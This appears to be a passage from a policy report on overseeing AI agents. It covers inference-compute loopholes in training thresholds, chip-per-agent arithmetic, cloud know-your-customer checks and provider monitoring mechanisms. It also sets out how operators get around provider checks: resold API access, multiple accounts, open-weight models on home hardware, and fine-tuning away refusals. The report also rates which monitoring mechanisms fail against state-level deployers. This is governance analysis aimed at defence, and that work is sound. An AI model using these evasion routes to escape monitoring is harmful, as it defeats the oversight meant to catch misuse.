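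A few products have built-in identifiers, but neither the frontier laws nor the July FRONTIER text imposes a general duty to include them. ChatGPT Agent, for example, signs its web requests, which OpenAI can arrange because it also operates the agent. Building an identifier into a model is much harder, because the model produces only text and the operator's software controls what is sent to a website. A law could require developers to sign requests from their own agents, but it couldn't ensure that a harness written by someone else would keep the signature.

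Limits on creating sub-agents are also only product choices, such as Claude Code's limit of five levels and Agent Swarm's limit of 300 sub-agents at once. A limit on depth alone is weak, because if every agent started three more, five levels would allow 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 = 363 sub-agents. A cap on the total number would be stricter, and a developer could require a person's approval to exceed it. An operator who uses the same model with different software can ignore both limits unless the company serving the model enforces them.

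The liability rule in the SAFE AI Act would apply whether or not customers kept these safeguards in place. If a research agent on the Lisbon trip sent the traveller's passport number to a stranger by mistake, the traveller might have a claim against the model's developer even if the agent's small operator had no money. The traveller would still need the operator's logs to show which model had acted, and two developers might blame each other if the mistake passed through both models. If the operator had built the agent to steal passport numbers, the theft would hardly be an unintended action by the model, so the developer might owe nothing under that rule.

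## Checks where models are run

An agent built to steal passport numbers needs a model for every step it takes. Unless the operator runs the model privately, the agent sends a request to another company's computers at each step, as does any unregistered sub-agent. Companies that serve models or rent out chips can therefore check agents long after training ends. The value of these checks depends on how much the companies can see and how many operators can run agents without them.

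### More compute at the time of use

Ord (2025) argues in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* that spending more compute on each task could defeat training thresholds altogether. The extra compute lets a model reason for longer, or try a problem many times and keep the best result.

By Ord's rule of thumb, ten times as much inference compute helps about as much as five times as much training compute. He gives the example of a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold, that gets 10,000 times the usual compute for a task. That is four tenfold increases:

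10²⁴ × 5⁴ ≈ 6 × 10²⁶

This is close to Ord's figure of 10²⁷ and well above the American threshold of 10²⁶. The estimate is rough because the studies behind the rule, one of them on board games, support using any factor from three to ten instead of five. That range would put the answer between 10²⁶ and 10²⁸.

Extra compute also stops helping at some point, which Ord considers the main limit on the argument. But he notes that engineers were quickly increasing the amount of compute a model could use before that happened. OpenAI's o3 made use of 10,000 times as much compute as the company's smallest reasoning model. The gains are largest where someone can check the answer objectively, as in mathematics and programming.

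Ord considers two changes to the thresholds and finds fault with both. Regulators could add the compute used to run a model to its training total. But the same model might then fall below the threshold when a traveller uses it and above it when a hacker does, and the developer couldn't know which before release. Alternatively, regulators could keep the threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP and add a lower one, perhaps 10²⁴, for models trained to benefit from long reasoning. Ord objects that this would be more complicated and less clear-cut. But the lower threshold would cover more of the models that matter for agents, though it would also bring in many smaller developers. A model the size of Wang and colleagues' small Qwen agents would cross it after about 6 trillion tokens of training.

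Events since then have mostly supported Ord's warning. Long reasoning is now an ordinary product feature. Google lets customers choose among four levels of thinking for its Gemini 3 models, and all four large providers that Ansari studied count reasoning tokens separately. Wang and colleagues found that teams of small agents matched a frontier model on some tasks that software could score. Meanwhile, California and New York have adopted thresholds that count only training compute.

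### How many agents one chip can serve

Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, give the compute a model needs for each token as roughly:

2N + 2 × L × d × n

N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token, L is the number of layers, n is the number of tokens in the context, and d is the width of the part of the model that relates each token to earlier ones. When the context is short, the first term dominates, so a model with 100 billion active parameters needs about 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token.

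An agent that handles a million tokens a day then needs 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP daily, as much as the whole Lisbon trip. A chip running at 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second, about 15% of an H100's rated 8-bit speed, would perform 2.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a day, enough in principle for about 130 such agents.

Memory is the main reason to expect fewer agents per chip. At one byte per parameter, 100 billion parameters take up 100 gigabytes, more than the 80 gigabytes on an H100. An H200 has 141 gigabytes, which leaves about 41 for the key-value cache, where the model stores data on each agent's context. Models that use only some of their parameters for each token still need memory for all of them, so a model with 100 billion active parameters may need several chips just to load.

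Memory also limits speed. An H200 takes about 21 milliseconds to read all the active parameters, which it must do to generate each token. Serving one agent at a time, it would generate about 48 tokens a second, or 4 million a day, which is enough for four agents rather than 130. Providers get much higher throughput by generating one token for each of many agents on each read, but every added agent needs memory for its own context.

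Long contexts further increase the computation each agent needs. With 100 layers and a width of 10,000, a context of 100,000 tokens makes the second term as large as the first, which cuts the number of agents from 130 to 65. Agents also tend to be busy at the same hours, so some capacity is idle at night. Reusing stored work on text the model has already read reduces the computation needed. Wang and colleagues ran at most three small agents per chip, although theirs worked for hours without a break.

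The table shows how many chips a fleet would need based on arithmetic alone, and how many it would need if all these problems cut each chip's output to a tenth.

| Agents, each using a million tokens a day | Chips by arithmetic alone | Chips at a tenth of that output |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.8 |
| 1,000 | 8 | 77 |
| 100,000 | 770 | 7,700 |

On either estimate, a provider should notice a customer running 100,000 agents. Chan and colleagues expected this of any deployment that uses so many resources. A customer running ten agents would look like any ordinary customer, but if a scam email takes 500 tokens, those agents could write 20,000 a day between them. A provider can therefore use compute to estimate how many agents a customer runs, but can't reliably judge from it how much harm they do.

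By the same arithmetic, an agent that used 10,000 times the usual compute all day would need about 77 chips. The extra compute wouldn't count towards a training threshold, but the chip supplier could see it, so Ord's loophole looks less complete. An operator could still spread the work among several suppliers, because the chips that run a model don't all have to be in one place, as they usually do for training.

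### Know-your-customer checks

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes four roles for companies that provide large amounts of compute. The companies would secure models against theft, keep records of who used how much compute, verify customers' identities and activities, and cut off customers who broke the rules. Airlines already similarly check passengers' identities, keep records and refuse boarding.

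The cloud company would run a know-your-customer check before a large job and keep a record, so that officials could find the person or business behind it if something went wrong. Heim and colleagues would limit the extra scrutiny to customers using enough compute to develop or run frontier models. They would also apply the rules to AI companies that own their data centres, so that a developer couldn't avoid them by calling its work internal. A developer like OpenAI would then be checking itself unless someone outside the company could inspect the records.

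The proposal applies mainly to companies that rent out computers for customers to use as they like. It doesn't cover services that offer a ready-made model, although Heim and colleagues think the same roles could help governments that wanted to regulate those services. This exclusion matters because most agents seem to use ready-made models. The two kinds of provider also have access to different information.

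| Provider | What it can usually see | What it usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Company renting out chips | The account, the amount of compute, and probably whether the job is training or running a model | The customer's prompts, data and purpose |
| Company serving a model | The account and every prompt and reply it processes | Who gave the customer the task, and what other suppliers' models are doing |

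Heim and colleagues believe billing records and basic technical data are enough to identify the type and size of a large job. A cloud company would need access to a customer's code and data to verify details such as which data the customer used. They hope secure hardware will eventually let customers prove such details without revealing everything else. Customers could also disguise their work or move it to a country with looser rules, so the scheme would need international support.

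In 2024, American law was moving toward such checks. The executive order that President Trump later revoked also called for cloud companies to identify foreign customers and report when those customers trained highly capable models. The frontier AI laws in the EU, California and New York place their main duties on developers rather than on companies that rent out chips.

The November 2026 export rule comes closer, because it gives exporters a reason to ask who a data centre's customers are. But it isn't a general duty to identify everyone who runs agents. The rule is about nationality, and the roughly 750 H100s it allows could in principle serve almost 100,000 agents, by the arithmetic above.

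### What model providers can already do

Ansari examined twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict the use of models, and found that fifteen already have a commercial basis. Providers count tokens, trace requests to accounts, filter outputs, limit how fast customers can send requests and suspend accounts. Two more are close to ready. One would classify work by which parts of a model it activates, and the other would run the model in sealed hardware that can prove which model produced an answer. Another two need more research, and the last, measuring the energy used by each request, is still speculative.

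These findings come mostly from company documentation saved in May 2026. They show that products exist but not how well they would work as regulation. In July, OpenAI had the models and the logs but still took more than a week to notice its agents working together.

Rate limits are the simplest way to restrict a fleet without reading its traffic. Ansari reports that Anthropic's lowest paid tier allowed 30,000 input tokens a minute and its highest numbered tier up to 10 million. If each agent used a million tokens a day, nearly all of them input, the lower limit would support about 43 agents and the higher one about 14,400. A new customer therefore couldn't quickly start a huge fleet on one account. But customers can open several accounts, and a higher limit doesn't always require a closer identity check. OpenAI's paid tiers, for example, depended on how much a customer had spent, and the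 top tier started at $1,000.

None of the twenty mechanisms follows a user's authority through a delegation chain. Ansari considered one that would check whether each handoff still matched the user's intention, but dropped it because no provider offered it and at most one academic source described it. Anthropic and Google sign some of a model's reasoning so that their own systems can detect changes when a customer sends it back. Google also signs tool calls. But in the Lisbon trip example, a bank at the end of the chain couldn't use those signatures to trace the request back to the traveller.

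Ansari also rated how well each mechanism resists people who might try to defeat it, including users, who send requests to a model, and deployers, who run the model for others.

| Resources of the person or group | Mechanisms adequate against a user, out of 20 | Mechanisms adequate against a deployer, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 13 | 9 |
| Medium | 6 | 2 |
| State-level | 3 | 0 |

Ansari rates 17 mechanisms as inadequate against a state-level deployer and three as partial protection. This is unsurprising, because a government with its own computers can run a model without the companies whose logs and filters make up most of the list. The partial rating for rate limits looks generous. Ansari reasons that even a state would need a commercial platform to reach commercial scale, but that seems doubtful for a state with large data centres.

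A second person reviewed seven of the twenty readiness ratings, agreed with five and rated the other two one step more cautiously. Agreement was 0.74 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, or 0.53 when near-misses counted as full disagreements. Seven is a small sample, and the review didn't cover the ratings against users and deployers, so the table is best read as one researcher's informed judgement. Its general pattern is still believable, because the checks depend on companies that a well-resourced opponent can avoid.

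A company that runs the model keeps some control even over altered versions. Fine-tuning can remove a model's built-in refusals, but not a separate filter or a limit on the customer's account. Those protections disappear only when the operator also controls the computers that run the model.

### Resold access and private machines

In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, describes attackers combining hacking software originally meant for security testing with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The agents exploited familiar weaknesses but made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent.

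This is direct evidence that attackers are getting around model providers' checks, though the NCSC's phrase doesn't show how many used each route. It also complicates Ord's prediction that open-weight models would become less important if good results required a lot of compute for each task, because users would have to pay for that compute. He may be right about the hardest problems, but attackers looking for an unpatched server seem to get by with less compute.

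A reseller gets accounts from a model's supplier and passes on requests from its own customers. The supplier can correctly identify the reseller without knowing who sent a particular request, much as a phone carrier may know only which company handed it a call. If 200 customers each ran ten agents through one reseller, the supplier would see one valuable customer with 2,000 agents, and an honest travel platform could look much the same.

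The supplier could require resellers to identify their own customers and give each one a separate code. Honest resellers might comply, especially if they risked losing access, but an illegal reseller would have little reason to. After losing one account, it could open another or use a stolen key. Rate limits on new accounts would slow it down, but they would also cause some problems for legitimate startups that grow quickly.

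Open-weight models create a larger gap in monitoring, but only some of them run without a provider that can monitor them. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) points out that a company hosting an open-weight model for others still receives usage data. If an operator rents chips to run the model, the cloud company can at least measure the compute. Monitoring becomes very difficult when many people run models on their own hardware.

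That hardware needn't be expensive. A 27-billion-parameter model compressed to half a byte per parameter takes up 13.5 gigabytes, which fits on a gaming graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. Ansari finds no shared way to monitor models on machines like this, and suggests falling back on rules for the chips. A single graphics card would attract little attention under those rules. Ansari also describes networks in which many people's computers each handle part of a single request.

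Checks at the target work regardless of where the attacker runs the model. An organisation that fixes an old flaw doesn't need to know whether the agent probing for it used a legal account, a resold one or a home computer. NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) accordingly advises organisations on how to protect themselves from these attacks.

### The privacy cost of reading queries

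A customer's identity and total usage reveal fairly little about what the customer is doing. A provider has to examine the requests themselves to distinguish a hotel booking from a theft, and those requests may contain emails, medical questions or passport numbers. Chan and colleagues warn that because a few companies provide most cloud computing, monitoring their users would mean monitoring much of society.

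Ansari compares this kind of monitoring to surveillance of communications, which is more intrusive than financial reporting. Whether privacy laws would permit monitoring detailed enough to enforce the rules is also unsettled. A cloud company that records every query learns about millions of people, rather than about the one business behind an enormous training job.

But providers already keep much of this information. According to Ansari, OpenAI normally keeps logs for 30 days to look for abuse, and approved customers can have their content excluded or choose zero retention. Google keeps some records for 90 days, or 60 days under separate terms for certain highly capable models. A law requiring automatic checks might therefore change little for customers with ordinary accounts. Hospitals and other customers that had arranged for nothing to be kept could lose much more if the law ended those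 exemptions.

Government access would be a bigger change than automatic checks. Chan and colleagues suggest giving officials only as much detail as they need. Officials might see totals for general research, records without names for studying a problem, and identifiable records only for a specific investigation, with an independent person's approval where necessary.

Stein and colleagues propose that governments start by collecting simple figures, such as the total volume of inference or how much each industry uses. Britain's statistics office already receives aggregate data from payment companies. Similar figures from model providers would show roughly how fast agent use was growing without anyone reading users' messages. However, they wouldn't identify individual fraudsters, and they would include chatbots as well as agents.

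Stronger privacy can also make misuse harder to detect. Sealed hardware can prove which model is running while keeping a customer's requests secret from the company that owns the machine. That secrecy would suit a hospital, but it would also hide a scam from the company's filters unless the filters ran inside the sealed system.

False alarms are another problem. Suppose a provider has a million accounts, 100 of which belong to criminals, and its software flags 90% of the criminals and 1% of everyone else. It would flag 90 criminals and 9,999 innocent customers, so fewer than one in a hundred flagged accounts would belong to a criminal. Automatically closing every flagged account would be indefensible. Having a person review each case would protect most of the innocent customers, but a stranger would then read what their agents had been doing.
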